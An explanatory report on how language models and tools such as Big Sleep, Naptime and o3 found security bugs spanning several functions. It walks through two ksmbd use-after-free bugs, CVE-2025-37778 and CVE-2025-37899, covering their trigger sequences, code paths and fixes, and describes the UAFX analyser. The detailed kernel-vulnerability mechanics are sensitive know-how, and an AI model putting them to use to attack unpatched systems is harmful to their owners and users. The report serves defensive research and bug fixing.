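# Cross-function reasoning in publicized vulnerabilities found by language models

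## Bugs that span several functions, and how models are asked to find them

Large language models are programs that produce text, including source code. Since late 2024, Google, Anthropic and independent researchers have used them to find security bugs in widely used software, including the database engine SQLite and the Linux kernel. A security bug, or vulnerability, is a mistake that may let an outsider crash a program, read its data or take it over. Many of these mistakes involve more than one function. Functions are the named blocks of code from which programmers build a program, and each can look correct even when the way they work together is wrong.

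Here is an invented case in C, the language of SQLite and of the Linux kernel:

```c
struct account { char *name; };

void close_account(struct account *a)
{
    free(a->name);
}

void print_receipt(struct account *a)
{
    printf("Goodbye, %s\n", a->name);
}

void handle_goodbye(struct account *a)
{
    close_account(a);
    print_receipt(a);
}
```

The variable `a` is a pointer, meaning that it holds the address of an account in memory, and `a->name` is a pointer to the customer's name. Calling `free` hands a piece of memory back so that the program can reuse it. `close_account` releases the name and `print_receipt` prints a name, and each function is fine on its own. But `handle_goodbye` calls `close_account` first, so the program then reads the name from memory that it has already released. Programmers call this a use-after-free. Often the old letters are still in place and the receipt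 looks normal, which is one reason such bugs survive testing. If other data has replaced them, the program treats that data as the name.

`handle_goodbye` calls the other two functions, so it is their caller and they are its callees. A program's call graph is a map with an arrow from every caller to each of its callees. Call depth is the number of calls followed outward from a starting function. From `handle_goodbye`, a depth of one includes `close_account` and `print_receipt`, and a depth of two adds `free` and `printf`. Someone who starts at `print_receipt` and only follows calls outward will never reach `close_account`, at any depth. To reach it, they have to go back to `handle_goodbye` and follow its call to `close_account`.

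Swapping the two lines in `handle_goodbye` fixes the example as long as the program does one thing at a time. But servers usually run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side and share memory. If one thread closes an account while another is still printing a receipt for it, the use-after-free can happen again, depending on the timing. A bug that depends on timing is called a race condition, and you can't rule it out by checking the order of the lines in any one function.

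The usual first remedy is a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. A lock alone isn't enough here, because the printing thread may get it just after the closing thread has freed the name. The closing thread must also set the pointer to `NULL`, the address that means "nothing", and the printing thread must check for `NULL` before it prints, both while holding the lock. Another remedy is a reference count, a tally of an object's current users. Each user adds one before using the object and subtracts one afterwards, and the program frees the object when the count reaches zero. Either remedy works only if every function that uses or frees the object follows the rule.

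### One prompt, or an agent with tools

The simplest way to ask a model for such a bug is to put selected code into one prompt with a little explanation. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how the security researcher Heelan did this with OpenAI's o3 model and ksmbd, the Linux kernel's file-sharing server. (A CVE number identifies a vulnerability in a public catalogue.) He started from the function that handles one type of request and added the functions it calls, to a call depth of three. He also included the code that reads requests from the network, passes them on and closes the connection, so that the model would not have to guess how various data structures were set up. The prompt named the type of bug to look for, use-after-free, and urged the model to report no bug rather than a doubtful one. The model had no tools, so it could not retrieve other files.

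In the other set-up, the model is an agent that works in steps, and software called a harness carries out its requests and returns the results. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, described an early harness called Naptime. Its code browser shows the source of any function the model names and lists the places that refer to it, so the model can follow the call graph in both directions. A Python interpreter does exact arithmetic and builds test inputs. A debugger runs the program and shows its state at a chosen point. When the model claims success, a controller checks the claim, typically by seeing whether the program crashes. Glazunov and Brand compiled the program with AddressSanitizer, which stops a program at an invalid memory access and so exposes many errors that would otherwise be silent.

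The set-up can greatly change the result. CyberSecEval 2, a collection of artificial test programs from Meta, includes buffer-overflow tests, in which the model must make a program write past the end of a block of memory. Given one attempt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 out of 1 on these tests with Meta's original prompt and 0.71 with Naptime. Not all of that gain comes from Naptime's tools, because the original prompt also forbade the model to write out any reasoning. The tests also differ greatly from finding bugs in SQLite. Each is a small program that certainly contains a bug, whereas much of real security research, as Glazunov and Brand point out, consists of finding the right place to look.

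Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind. For the first SQLite bug, Project Zero gave the agent a recent change to SQLite's source and the developers' description of it, then asked the agent to search the current code for related problems. This is a form of variant analysis, the search for unfixed bugs that resemble one already fixed, and it gives the agent a starting point.

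Anthropic's researchers gave their agents less guidance in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They ran the model, Claude Mythos Preview, in a container without Internet access that held the program and its source code, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt that amounts to a request to find a vulnerability. Each agent also got a particular file to focus on. The model had ranked the files beforehand, from 1 to 5, by how likely they were to hold interesting bugs. Once the agents had finished, a final agent received each bug report and judged whether the bug was real and worth attention.

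Far less is public about the second SQLite bug. Walker (2025), writing for Google in *A summer of security*, said Big Sleep found it using the company's threat intelligence (information about what attackers were doing). Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, added that a human doing the same work would have had to pore over two versions of the source code. Neither source gives the prompt or says how much code the agent read. The official entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), lists the finder as a Google researcher "with assistance from Google Big Sleep", which seems to give the human a larger role than Walker's wording does.

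A run is one independent attempt by a model at a task, either a prompt and its answer or an agent's whole series of steps. Runs on identical material differ, so a single run provides little evidence in any set-up, and Heelan therefore sent each of his prompts 100 times. Glazunov and Brand also used separate runs to pursue separate ideas, because they had hoped a model would weigh several distinct hypotheses within one run but found this highly inefficient.

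A miss is a run that fails to report a bug known to be in the code, and a false positive is a report of a bug that is not there. A run can produce both if the model overlooks the real bug and describes an imaginary one. Heelan counts as false negatives only the runs in which the model reported no bug at all, so the number of misses by the definition here is higher than his figure. Because a miss requires a known bug, nobody can give a miss rate for a new discovery until someone repeats the search.

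### How much code a bug involves

Announcements often do not distinguish between the functions on the bug's path, the code needed to judge whether the bug is real, and the code the model received.

The functions on a bug's path are those whose behaviour one must know to state the bug correctly. The invented example has three, plus the library's `free`. *On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured something close to this in 769 known vulnerabilities in open-source C and C++ software. In 24.3% of them, the function that developers had to patch was different from the one in which the harm first appears. In those cases, the chain from patch to harm ran through 2.8 functions on average, so the typical path is short even for a bug that crosses functions.

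Judging whether a bug is real can take much more reading. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) gives the example of a function that divides by a number it receives from its caller. If that number is zero, the program crashes. The division is in one function, but whether a zero can reach it depends on every caller, any of which might already check for it.

Two researchers on that team examined 300 functions that popular datasets label as vulnerable and confirmed that 151 were. All 151 required information from outside the function. Depending on the dataset, that information was in another function in 43% to 52% of cases, and in the arguments, the values that callers pass in, in 40% to 47%. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Is the Verifier*, found a lower share, 99 of 138 vulnerable functions, or 71.7%. Their judge was a language model that had read a summary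 of the confirmed defect, which may make a function look easier to judge alone. Because the samples and judges differed, the gap between 72% and 100% probably means little. Both shares are far above 24.3% because they measure how often judging a function requires outside information, and a bug whose cause and harm sit in one function can still depend on what its callers do.

The system in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) examines single functions. It reports each finding as a "potential" vulnerability and states the condition in the surrounding code that the finding depends on, which somebody still has to check.

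Supplied context, finally, is all the code and explanation given to the model, measured in lines or in tokens (the word fragments a model reads). It can be too small to reveal a bug. *VULPO* (2025) describes a Linux kernel function that uses the result of a helper without checking for `NULL`. The helper can return `NULL` when memory runs out, but this is only visible in the code it calls. Qwen3-4B, a small model, consistently judged the function safe when given that function alone, but identified the missing check when also given the helper and the function the helper calls.

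Giving a model more code does not reliably help, though. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), models scored best overall when given the function alone, and adding callers or callees did not consistently improve their accuracy. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) also found that adding context naively does not solve the problem. These scores call for some caution, because a model can label a function correctly for a bad reason. A simple classifier that Risse and colleagues trained only on word counts came close to the best published detectors on the same datasets. Still, there is no reason to assume that a model uses code well just because the code is in its prompt.

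The ksmbd experiments show how much the quantities can differ. Heelan estimated that a person checking his benchmark bug would have to read about 3,300 lines, counting every ksmbd function called between the arrival of a packet and the harm. His first prompt contained about that much code, and a later one contained about 12,000 lines with the same bug. Saying that a model found a bug in 12,000 lines therefore describes the size of the prompt, which a reader can easily mistake for the length of the reasoning. The supplied context is harder to measure for agents because it depends on what the agent opens during the run. Google Project Zero published highlights of its successful SQLite run, but left out steps and gave no total for the code that the agent read. The sections on the individual bugs report these three quantities for each case, as far as the finders' accounts allow.

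### The cases in order

The first date below is the discovery date, and the others are announcement dates. At least two of the bugs were public before the announcement dates. MITRE gives 27 June 2025 for the second SQLite bug, and FreeBSD's advisory is dated 26 March 2026, as flyingpenguin's critical blog post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* notes. The advisory credits Carlini "using Claude" without naming a version, but according to the same post, he later confirmed that it was Mythos Preview.

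- October 2024: SQLite, a write outside an array, found by Big Sleep before the faulty code reached an official release.
- May 2025: ksmbd, two use-after-free bugs, one that Heelan found by hand and used as a test, and one that o3 reported during the testing.
- July 2025: SQLite again, a memory error involving a number too large for its storage, credited to a Google researcher and Big Sleep.
- April 2026: OpenBSD, a 27-year-old bug in its networking code, found with Mythos Preview.
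- April 2026: FreeBSD, a 17-year-old buffer overflow in its network file server, found with Mythos Preview.
- April 2026: FFmpeg, a 16-year-old bug in its decoder for H.264 video, found with Mythos Preview.

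## The ksmbd Kerberos bug: freed in one function, used in another

CVE-2025-37778, which Heelan found by hand and then used to test o3, is a use-after-free in the ksmbd code that logs users in. He thought it made a good benchmark because an outsider can reach that code over the network, and because the bug takes some working out but isn't very complicated.

ksmbd shares files using SMB, the protocol that Windows also uses for this purpose. Before a client (the computer that wants the files) can open anything, it must log in by sending a session-setup request. If the login succeeds, the server keeps a session, which is a record of the login that later requests refer to by number. In ksmbd, the session contains a pointer, `sess->user`, to a separate object that describes the user.

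A client can log in with Kerberos, a system in which a central server vouches for the user by issuing a ticket. Tickets expire, so the client may have to prove its identity again during a session, which is called re-authentication. Microsoft's *3.3.5.5 Receiving an SMB2 SESSION_SETUP Request*, part of the SMB specification, covers both cases. A session-setup request with session number zero starts a new login, but if the request carries the number of a session that is already valid, the server should treat it as a re-authentication.

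ksmbd's Kerberos code then freed the user object from the first login before determining whether the new login attempt would succeed.

### The code in order

The sketch below shows the three functions that matter here, omitting most of their code but keeping the order of events. It is based on the pre-fix versions of `smb2pdu.c` and `auth.c`, two Linux kernel source files by the ksmbd developer Jeon.

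```c
int smb2_sess_setup(...)
{
    sess = ...;                       /* find or create the session */
    rc = krb5_authenticate(...);
    if (rc == 0)
        sess->state = SMB2_SESSION_VALID;

    if (rc < 0) {                     /* the login failed */
        if (sess->user && sess->user->flags & ...)    /* READ */
            try_delay = true;
        sess->state = SMB2_SESSION_EXPIRED;
        ...
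    }
}

int krb5_authenticate(...)
{
    if (sess->state == SMB2_SESSION_VALID)
        ksmbd_free_user(sess->user);  /* FREE */

    if (ksmbd_krb5_authenticate(sess, ...) != 0)
        return -EINVAL;               /* an error code */
    ...
    return 0;
}

int ksmbd_krb5_authenticate(sess, ...)
{
    if (...)                          /* any of five problems */
        return error;
    sess->user = user;                /* REPLACE */
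    return 0;
}
```

Suppose a logged-in client re-authenticates. `smb2_sess_setup`, which handles session-setup requests, finds the existing session and calls `krb5_authenticate`. The session is already valid, so `krb5_authenticate` frees the user object. Freeing memory does not change the pointers to it, so `sess->user` still holds the old address and is now a stale, or dangling, pointer.

`krb5_authenticate` then calls the similarly named `ksmbd_krb5_authenticate`, which sends the client's login data to a helper program outside the kernel. If all goes well, `ksmbd_krb5_authenticate` creates a new user object and stores its address in `sess->user`, and the stale pointer is gone. But it can give up at five points before that:

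- The helper sends no reply.
- The helper rejects the login.
- The helper's answer to the client is too big for the space available.
- The session key is too long.
- ksmbd fails to create the new user object.

In all five cases, the function returns an error code and leaves `sess->user` unchanged. `krb5_authenticate` then also returns an error, and `smb2_sess_setup` goes to its error-handling code, which is partly meant to slow down password guessing. That code checks the user's flags, and if one particular flag is set, ksmbd waits five seconds before the client can try again. The code reads the flags through `sess->user`, which still points to memory that ksmbd has already freed.

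The error-handling code checks that `sess->user` isn't `NULL`, but a stale pointer isn't `NULL`, so it passes the check. Heelan (2025) wrote the first fix, which set the pointer to `NULL` immediately after the free, and the kernel's developers committed it on 15 April 2025. This made the existing check work, but the fix later proved inadequate because a second connection can use the same session.

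ksmbd's other login method, NTLM, which relies on a password, did not have this problem. Its function, `ntlm_authenticate`, is in the same file and also has to deal with re-authentication. It creates a temporary user object for the new attempt, compares it with the one in the session, and frees the temporary one. The session's own user object stays where it is whether or not the attempt succeeds. Heelan's second patch gave the Kerberos code much the same arrangement. Someone who compared the two functions before the fix might well have become suspicious, since they treat the same situation differently. The comparison alone would not have shown that the Kerberos version was wrong, though.

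According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-37778* (2025), the bug affects kernels from version 5.15 onwards that lack the fix. The faulty code is only present in kernels built with Kerberos support for ksmbd. Without that support, `krb5_authenticate` only returns an error.

### What `krb5_authenticate` leaves open

Read on its own, `krb5_authenticate` looks suspicious because it frees an object and then calls a function that might replace it, but it could still be safe. Heelan thinks whoever wrote the code assumed that either `ksmbd_krb5_authenticate` would supply a new user object, or nothing would touch `sess->user` after an error. Disproving this assumption takes three inferences, each of which depends on code outside `krb5_authenticate`.

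The free happens only if the session is already valid when the login begins. `krb5_authenticate` tests for this, but that function alone doesn't show whether a client can bring it about or the test is just a precaution. `smb2_sess_setup` shows that a client can. It marks a session as valid after a successful login by Kerberos or NTLM. When a later request carries the session's number, it looks up the session, refuses it if it has expired, and otherwise sends it on to authentication.

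A call graph doesn't show this connection, because the first login and the re-authentication are separate requests and neither calls the other. The link is `sess->state`, a value that the first request leaves in memory and the second reads. To infer this, a reader has to think of `smb2_sess_setup` as running twice on the same session and ask what the first run leaves for the second.

`krb5_authenticate` passes the whole session to `ksmbd_krb5_authenticate`, which could therefore replace `sess->user`. The error check shows that the call can fail, but not whether the pointer is still stale afterward. `ksmbd_krb5_authenticate` could have removed the stale pointer by clearing it at the start or by storing a new object before running its checks. Readers have to open the function to see that the only line that changes `sess->user` comes after all five exits. One of those exits is an ordinary rejected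 login, so the pointer can stay stale without anything unusual going wrong in the server.

In the version that Heelan examined, `krb5_authenticate` returns immediately after the error, and its caller, `smb2_sess_setup`, keeps the session and reads the flags from the freed user object. Only then does it mark the session as expired. Someone reading `krb5_authenticate` alone would have to guess what the caller does, and might naturally assume that ksmbd discards the session after a failed login. The error-handling code did once destroy the session, until a separate change to the Linux kernel replaced that step with the five-second delay and the reading of the flags. (Destroying the session would have been safe only if the clean-up code left the freed user object alone.)

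The error code that `smb2_sess_setup` receives doesn't indicate whether the pointer is stale. `krb5_authenticate` also returns `-EINVAL` if it stores a new user object but then fails to generate an encryption key, and in that case reading the flags is safe. Whoever wrote the error-handling code would therefore have needed to know what happens two calls further down.

The bug probably puts more than the flags at risk. MITRE also lists a double free, in which ksmbd frees the same memory twice, so the stale pointer must be able to reach other code too.

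The bug exists only if all three inferences hold. If ksmbd rejected valid sessions, the free would never run. If `ksmbd_krb5_authenticate` always replaced the pointer, no stale pointer would remain. If no code used `sess->user` after a failed login, the old address would be harmless. A reader who calls the code vulnerable after reading only `krb5_authenticate` is right about this version of ksmbd, but would wrongly say the same about a version in which any one of the inferences was false.

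The official three-sentence description in NVD's *CVE-2025-37778 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, covers the free in `krb5_authenticate`, the missing replacement in `ksmbd_krb5_authenticate` and the later use in `smb2_sess_setup`. These are the three functions on the bug's path. `ksmbd_free_user` could count as a fourth, but its purpose is clear from its name.

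### One thread is enough

A single thread can trigger the bug without a race. It enters `smb2_sess_setup`, calls `krb5_authenticate`, frees the user object, fails to replace it, returns, and reads the freed object's flags. The thread's own calls and returns fix the order of these steps, so the invalid read would occur even if the server had only one client with one connection.

The connection's lock doesn't prevent this bug. `smb2_sess_setup` takes the lock near the beginning and releases it at the end, so the same thread frees the object and then reads it while holding the lock.

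According to MITRE's entry, also, "no race or uncontrolled condition is involved". The kernel project's severity score in that entry is 9.8 out of 10. NVD's score, as the security company Intruder lists it, is 7.8, mainly because NVD assumes the attacker already has some access to the machine, which is odd for a bug in the login code of a network server. Both scores are based on a rating of low attack complexity, which would be unusual if success depended on winning a race.

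The mistake happens every time, but an ordinary test of failed logins could still pass. The freed memory may still hold the old data, as with the receipt in the invented example, and ksmbd then decides correctly whether to delay the client.

### One call apart, 3,300 lines to read

`smb2_sess_setup` calls `krb5_authenticate` directly, so the call depth between the free and the read is one, the minimum for two different functions. noperator measured this distance in *slice* while testing a tool that selects code for models to examine. The two lines are about 300 lines apart in the same file.

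The direction of the search matters, however, as it did in the invented example. The read is in the caller of the function that does the free, so following the calls that function makes leads to `ksmbd_krb5_authenticate` but never to `smb2_sess_setup`. Heelan avoided this problem by starting from `smb2_sess_setup`, which is above both other functions in the call graph.

Even from there, Heelan needed a call depth of three to include everything relevant. He doesn't break this down by level, but the source code suggests why three were needed. Depth one adds `krb5_authenticate`, so a reader can see both the free and the read but still has to guess whether anything replaces the pointer in between. Depth two adds `ksmbd_krb5_authenticate`, with its five exits. Depth three adds the functions it calls to contact the helper program and create a new user object, which presumably show when the helper's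 reply can be missing and when creating the object can fail.

Each level also adds a lot of code unrelated to the bug. `smb2_sess_setup` handles NTLM logins as well as Kerberos ones, creates sessions, and attaches further connections to them, so following all of its calls to depth three brings in the functions for those jobs too. With the code for receiving requests and closing connections, his first prompt came to 3,300 lines, or about 27,000 tokens.

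| What one counts | Size |
|---|---|
| Calls between the function that reads and the function that frees | 1 |
| The three functions on the bug's path, in full | about 380 lines |
| Heelan's minimum, from the arrival of a packet to the harm | about 3,300 lines |
| All of ksmbd's source, as noperator counted it | about 26,400 lines |

The 380 lines are a simple count of the three functions in the two source files from before the fix, and `smb2_sess_setup` accounts for about 250 of them. Heelan calls his 3,300 lines a minimum. Most of them don't affect the bug, but a reader has to check them to be sure that none rejects the request earlier or changes `sess->user`. The 3,300 lines are only an eighth of ksmbd, so the search was already much narrower than one that starts with the whole program.

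Heelan also judged that he could take a colleague through the entire code path in ten minutes. The colleague would need little background on the Linux kernel or the SMB protocol, and would need to know only the parts of ksmbd that handle connections and session setup. Heelan must have meant showing the colleague only the relevant lines, which he already knew, because reading all 3,300 lines in that time would mean reading more than five a second. o3 had to find the relevant lines by itself, and it reported the bug in 8 of 100 runs.

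## The ksmbd session-logoff bug: one connection frees what another is using

CVE-2025-37899 is a use-after-free involving `sess->user`, the same pointer as in the Kerberos bug, but here the free happens when a client logs off. One thread frees the object, which has no reference count, while another thread can still reach it. Heelan first learned of the bug from one of o3's answers when he repeated his test with the code for every type of SMB request in the prompt, not just session setup. As far as he knew in May 2025, nobody had publicly discussed a model finding this kind of bug between threads before.

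### Two connections to one session

A client normally logs in over one network connection. Since version 3.0, SMB has also let a client attach more connections to its existing session, mainly to move data faster. This feature is called multichannel, and attaching a new connection is called session binding.

In ksmbd, a client binds by sending a session-setup request with a special flag, so `smb2_sess_setup` also handles binding. In the Linux kernel source from before the fix, binding requires, among other things, that the server has multichannel enabled, that the request is signed and comes from the same client as the session, and that the session has completed its login and not expired. The function also rejects guests, which it identifies by reading the user object through `sess->user`.

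After binding, the two connections share one session object and therefore one user object. ksmbd handles requests in worker threads, so a request on one connection can run at the same time as a request on the other. The lock that `smb2_sess_setup` holds doesn't prevent this, because every connection has its own.

### What happens at logoff

This is the logoff code before the fix, shortened but in its original order:

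```c
int smb2_session_logoff(...)
{
    ksmbd_conn_lock(conn);
    ...
    ksmbd_all_conn_set_status(sess_id, KSMBD_SESS_NEED_RECONNECT);
    ksmbd_conn_unlock(conn);

    ksmbd_close_session_fds(work);
    ksmbd_conn_wait_idle(conn);       /* WAIT */
    ...
    down_write(&conn->session_lock);
    sess->state = SMB2_SESSION_EXPIRED;
    up_write(&conn->session_lock);

    ksmbd_free_user(sess->user);      /* FREE */
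    sess->user = NULL;                /* CLEAR */
    ...
}
```

The function first marks the session's connections as needing to reconnect. Before processing, almost every request goes through `smb2_check_user_session`, which rejects requests on marked connections. Requests that have already passed this check keep running, so logoff needs to wait for them to finish before it frees anything they use.

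`ksmbd_conn_wait_idle` waits until fewer than two requests, counting the logoff request itself, are running on the connection it receives as an argument. Requests on the session's other connections don't affect the wait. The function's single statement appears in full in a copy of the kernel source kept by OpenBMC, a server-firmware project.

The function uses two locks but releases both before it frees the user object. Both locks belong to the connection that is logging off, so holding them longer would not normally block a thread working for another connection.

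The table shows how the bug can happen, with time running downwards:

| First connection | Second connection |
|---|---|
| The client logs in, and the session now points to a user object. | |
| | The client binds this connection to the same session. |
| | A request to open a file arrives. `smb2_check_user_session` finds the session and takes a reference on it, but takes none on the user object. |
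| A logoff request arrives. ksmbd marks the session's connections as needing to reconnect. | The open request has already passed the check and keeps running. |
| `ksmbd_conn_wait_idle` sees no other request on this connection and returns. | The open request is still running. |
| `ksmbd_free_user` frees the user object. | |
| | If the request reads the user now, it reads freed memory. |
| Logoff sets `sess->user` to `NULL`. | |
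| | If the request first looks at `sess->user` now, it finds a null pointer, and using that pointer causes an error. |

Unlike the Kerberos bug, this is a race condition, because a request is safe if it finishes with the user object before the free. o3's report described the read of freed memory as a possible route to taking over the kernel, and the null pointer as a way to make the server unavailable.

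### The facts and the functions that hold them

To state the bug correctly, one has to combine facts from at least six functions:

| Function | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| `smb2_sess_setup` | A second connection can join an existing session. |
| `smb2_check_user_session` | A running request has a reference on the session but none on the user object. |
| `ksmbd_conn_wait_idle` | The wait covers one connection only. |
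| `smb2_session_logoff` | Logoff frees the user object after that wait, without a lock that would stop the other thread. |
| `ksmbd_free_user` | The function releases the memory at once, without checking for other users. |
| Any handler that reads `sess->user`, such as `smb2_open` | A request can still need the user object after its initial check. |

Most of these functions look reasonable on their own. `ksmbd_conn_wait_idle`, for instance, does what its name suggests, but logoff needs a broader wait. The logoff code does not call `ksmbd_conn_wait_idle_sess_id`, a function in the same source file whose name suggests a wait for a whole session.

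ksmbd counts the users of each session, but the count only delays the destruction of the session object. Logoff frees the user object separately. In the invented example, this would be like counting the users of an `account` while `close_account` frees the name regardless of the count. The reference count is probably the easiest part to misread. Code by Jeon shows that ksmbd gives up a request's reference just before sending the reply, so a reader might conclude that everything belonging to the session is safe until then.

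This code is short. Before the fix, `smb2_session_logoff` had 52 lines, `smb2_check_user_session` had 45 and `ksmbd_conn_wait_idle` had four. The part of `smb2_sess_setup` that handles binding adds about 60. These come to roughly 160 lines, plus the free function and a line or two from a handler that reads the user, out of about 12,000 in the prompt. Heelan estimated how much a person would have to read to confirm the Kerberos bug, but he gives no such estimate for this one.

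### ksmbd had once waited for the other connections

Jeon's *ksmbd: fix racy issue from smb2 close and logoff with multichannel* fixed an earlier bug involving logoff and a second connection. Logoff freed the record of a client's connection to a shared folder while another request, which was closing a file, was still using that record. The fix made logoff wait for the remaining requests on all of the session's connections. Jeon's entry in *Fixed five CVE vulnerabilities of ksmbd* links the change to Linux 6.4 and to two CVE numbers from 2023.

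A later change removed that wait. Jeon reasoned that ksmbd destroys a session only once the connections bound to it are gone, so logoff didn't need to wait for them. The argument is sound for the session object, but it doesn't cover the user object, because logoff freed that object itself rather than leaving it until the session was destroyed.

The deleted code found every connection that used the session and waited for each to finish its requests. With that code, the logoff in the table should have paused until the open request was done, and the free would have been safe. Someone reading only the current source would not know this, because the shorter wait looks like an ordinary design choice.

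### No calls lead from the free to the use

Following the calls from `smb2_session_logoff` leads to `ksmbd_free_user` and then to `kfree`, the kernel's function for releasing memory. Following the calls from `smb2_open` leads to the code for opening files. Neither path reaches the other function, and increasing the call depth only adds more code of the same kind.

Going back up one call was enough for the Kerberos bug, but it is less useful here. The logoff handler and `smb2_open` share a caller, the code that chooses a handler for each incoming request. But that code calls them for separate requests, and a call graph doesn't show that two threads can be running it at once for the same session.

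The two handlers share the session object, which both threads reach through the pointer `work->sess`. An agent with a code browser like Naptime's could therefore find both the free and the use by searching for every place that frees or reads `sess->user`. The search would also return many harmless matches, and someone would still have to work out which of them can run at the same time as the free.

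Heelan's original idea was to expand one handler at a time. His session-setup prompt started from a function that never calls logoff, so o3 could not have found this free in it. A separate prompt for logoff would have contained the free but probably none of the ordinary handlers that read the user. A model might still have guessed that such handlers exist, since a server presumably needs to know whose files it is opening. With all the handlers in one prompt, the model did not have to guess.

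### Why setting the pointer to `NULL` is not enough

Logoff sets `sess->user` to `NULL` straight after the free, as Heelan's first fix for the Kerberos bug did. This works with one thread, because nothing can happen between the two statements. With two threads, the second can read the old address from `sess->user` after the free but before the pointer is set to `NULL`.

Reversing the two statements would not fix the bug either. To read a user's flags, a thread fetches the address from `sess->user` and then reads the memory at that address. If another thread clears the pointer and frees the object between those steps, the first thread still has the old address and reads freed memory. Checking for `NULL` first, as the error-handling code in `smb2_sess_setup` does, is also unsafe because another thread can free the object right after the check.

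*Statically Discover Cross-Entry Use-After-Free Vulnerabilities in the Linux Kernel* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a real bug with the statements in that reversed order, in the kernel's code for combining several disks into one. The function `md_unregister_thread` copies a shared pointer, checks the copy, sets the shared pointer to `NULL` while holding a lock, and then frees the object. If two threads enter the function together, both can copy the pointer before either clears it, and one can then use the object after the other has freed it. The lock doesn't prevent this because each thread makes its copy before taking the lock.

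Heelan noticed the flaw in his Kerberos fix when he read o3's report on logoff. The logoff code already did what he had proposed for the Kerberos code and was still vulnerable. He had used session binding to reach an earlier bug in ksmbd, but had not thought of it when he wrote the fix. The remaining race has its own entry, OSV's *CVE-2025-37924* (2025), in a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software.

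The race also predated the incomplete fix. The original code freed the old user object even when re-authentication then succeeded, and a request on another connection could have been using that object at the time. The simpler, single-threaded bug made this race easy to overlook. Someone can describe that bug perfectly without knowing about session binding, and so still propose an inadequate fix.

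Heelan then went back to o3's reports on the Kerberos bug. Some repeated his mistake and recommended setting the pointer to `NULL`. In others, o3 pointed out that this would be insufficient because a second connection could bind to the session. He doesn't say how many there were of each, and his two experiments produced only nine reports of that bug, too few to tell much about how often o3 gets the fix right. The reports that identified the problem do show that the necessary information was available from the code and explanations in the prompt.

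He concluded that, in theory, he would have written a better fix with o3's help than he did alone. He said "in theory" because so many of the reports were false that he might not have read each one carefully enough to notice the better advice.

### The fix, and two descriptions of the bug

The logoff fix removes four lines and adds none. This is the whole change to the code, from the version that Kalashnikov and Heelan, in *ksmbd: fix use-after-free in session logoff*, prepared for Linux 6.6:

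```diff
-	if (sess->user) {
-		ksmbd_free_user(sess->user);
-		sess->user = NULL;
-	}
```

The code that destroys the session now frees the user object, and logoff no longer does. Because the session has a reference count, ksmbd cannot destroy it while a request still holds a reference. The reference that `smb2_check_user_session` takes on the session therefore also protects the user object, and the developers did not have to add a lock or a second reference count.

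Heelan's second Kerberos fix, which made re-authentication work much as it does in the NTLM code, also leaves in place the object that other threads may be using. The logoff fix comes directly after this Kerberos fix in the kernel's history, as Heelan's original commit shows.

Older kernels took longer to get the logoff fix. NVD's *CVE-2025-37899 Detail* (2025), last changed in May 2025, links to three versions of the fix, one for each of three kernel branches. OSV's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025), updated in April 2026, lists five versions.

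The official description, which comes from the text of the fix, matches o3's report on the main points. In both, logoff frees the user object while another connection may be using it. In o3's example, that connection is already bound and is busy with any normal request, such as writing to a file. The official text instead describes a connection whose request to bind is still being processed, so the function reading the user object is `smb2_sess_setup`.

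This difference changes which functions are on the bug's path. `smb2_check_user_session` has no effect in the official example, because it lets session-setup requests through without looking up a session. The mark that logoff places on connections may not help there either, because logoff marks only connections that belong to a session or have previously bound to one, which excludes a new connection.

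o3's account explains more of the cause. It includes the missing reference on the user object and the fact that logoff waits for only one connection, neither of which is in the official text. It also makes a much bigger claim about the harm, that an attacker could run code of their choice in the kernel, while the official text says nothing about consequences. A programmer who had only the official example might try to protect session setup alone and leave every other handler exposed. The actual fix protects them all.

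Heelan wrote the fix and its description after reading o3's report, so the agreement between the two accounts is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been written independently. Jeon's approval of the change is a separate check, because the code is his.

### How a static analyser looks for such bugs

Zhang and colleagues built UAFX, a program that examines source code without running it (a static analyser), to find what they call cross-entry use-after-free bugs. An entry function is one that something outside the program can trigger independently, such as a system call, which a program uses to request a service from the kernel. A use-after-free bug is cross-entry if one call to an entry function frees memory and another later uses it. Both calls may happen in the same thread, one after the other, so the term covers more than race conditions.

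The logoff bug is cross-entry if each ksmbd handler counts as an entry function. In the Kerberos bug, the free and the read happen during the same session-setup request, so it isn't cross-entry, but an earlier request has to make the session valid. Mixed cases like this seem to be common. Zhang and colleagues examined 23 known use-after-free bugs in Linux device drivers, all found by Syzkaller, which automatically tests the kernel with generated inputs. Seventeen were cross-entry, and five of the other six still needed a separate call to set up the conditions for the bug.

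UAFX first analyses each entry function separately. It records what the function frees and uses, which locks it takes, which conditions it checks, and which objects it stores in or fetches from shared pointers. It then matches these records across functions. If one function stores an object in a shared pointer and another fetches it from there, both can reach the same memory, even though neither calls the other. In the logoff bug, the shared pointer would be `sess->user`.

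A match is only a candidate, because something may force the use to happen before the free. UAFX therefore turns the relevant facts into statements about order. For example, the free must come before the use, and two stretches of code that hold the same lock can't overlap. A general-purpose solver then looks for an order of events that satisfies all the statements. If there is none, UAFX drops the candidate. Otherwise it issues a warning with the order the solver found, similar to the table of the two connections above.

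Most of the work is ruling out candidate bugs, and this step removed 98.5% of them in the typical module. UAFX had to analyze an average of about 15 condition checks for each genuine bug that remained, and almost all of these bugs involved at least one lock.

The two reviewers still spent about a week sorting the results by hand. UAFX issued 977 warnings about 34 kernel modules, of which they judged 78, or 8%, correct. Once they had rejected one warning, a text search removed others with the same cause. Zhang and colleagues give a precision of about 44% because they count only the false alarms that a person had to look at. At the time of publication, the confirmed warnings corresponded to ten separate bugs.

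UAFX detected 15 of the 23 known driver bugs, including 13 of the 17 cross-entry ones. The researchers could not obtain either of two earlier tools, so they estimated from the published designs that the better one would have detected at most seven.

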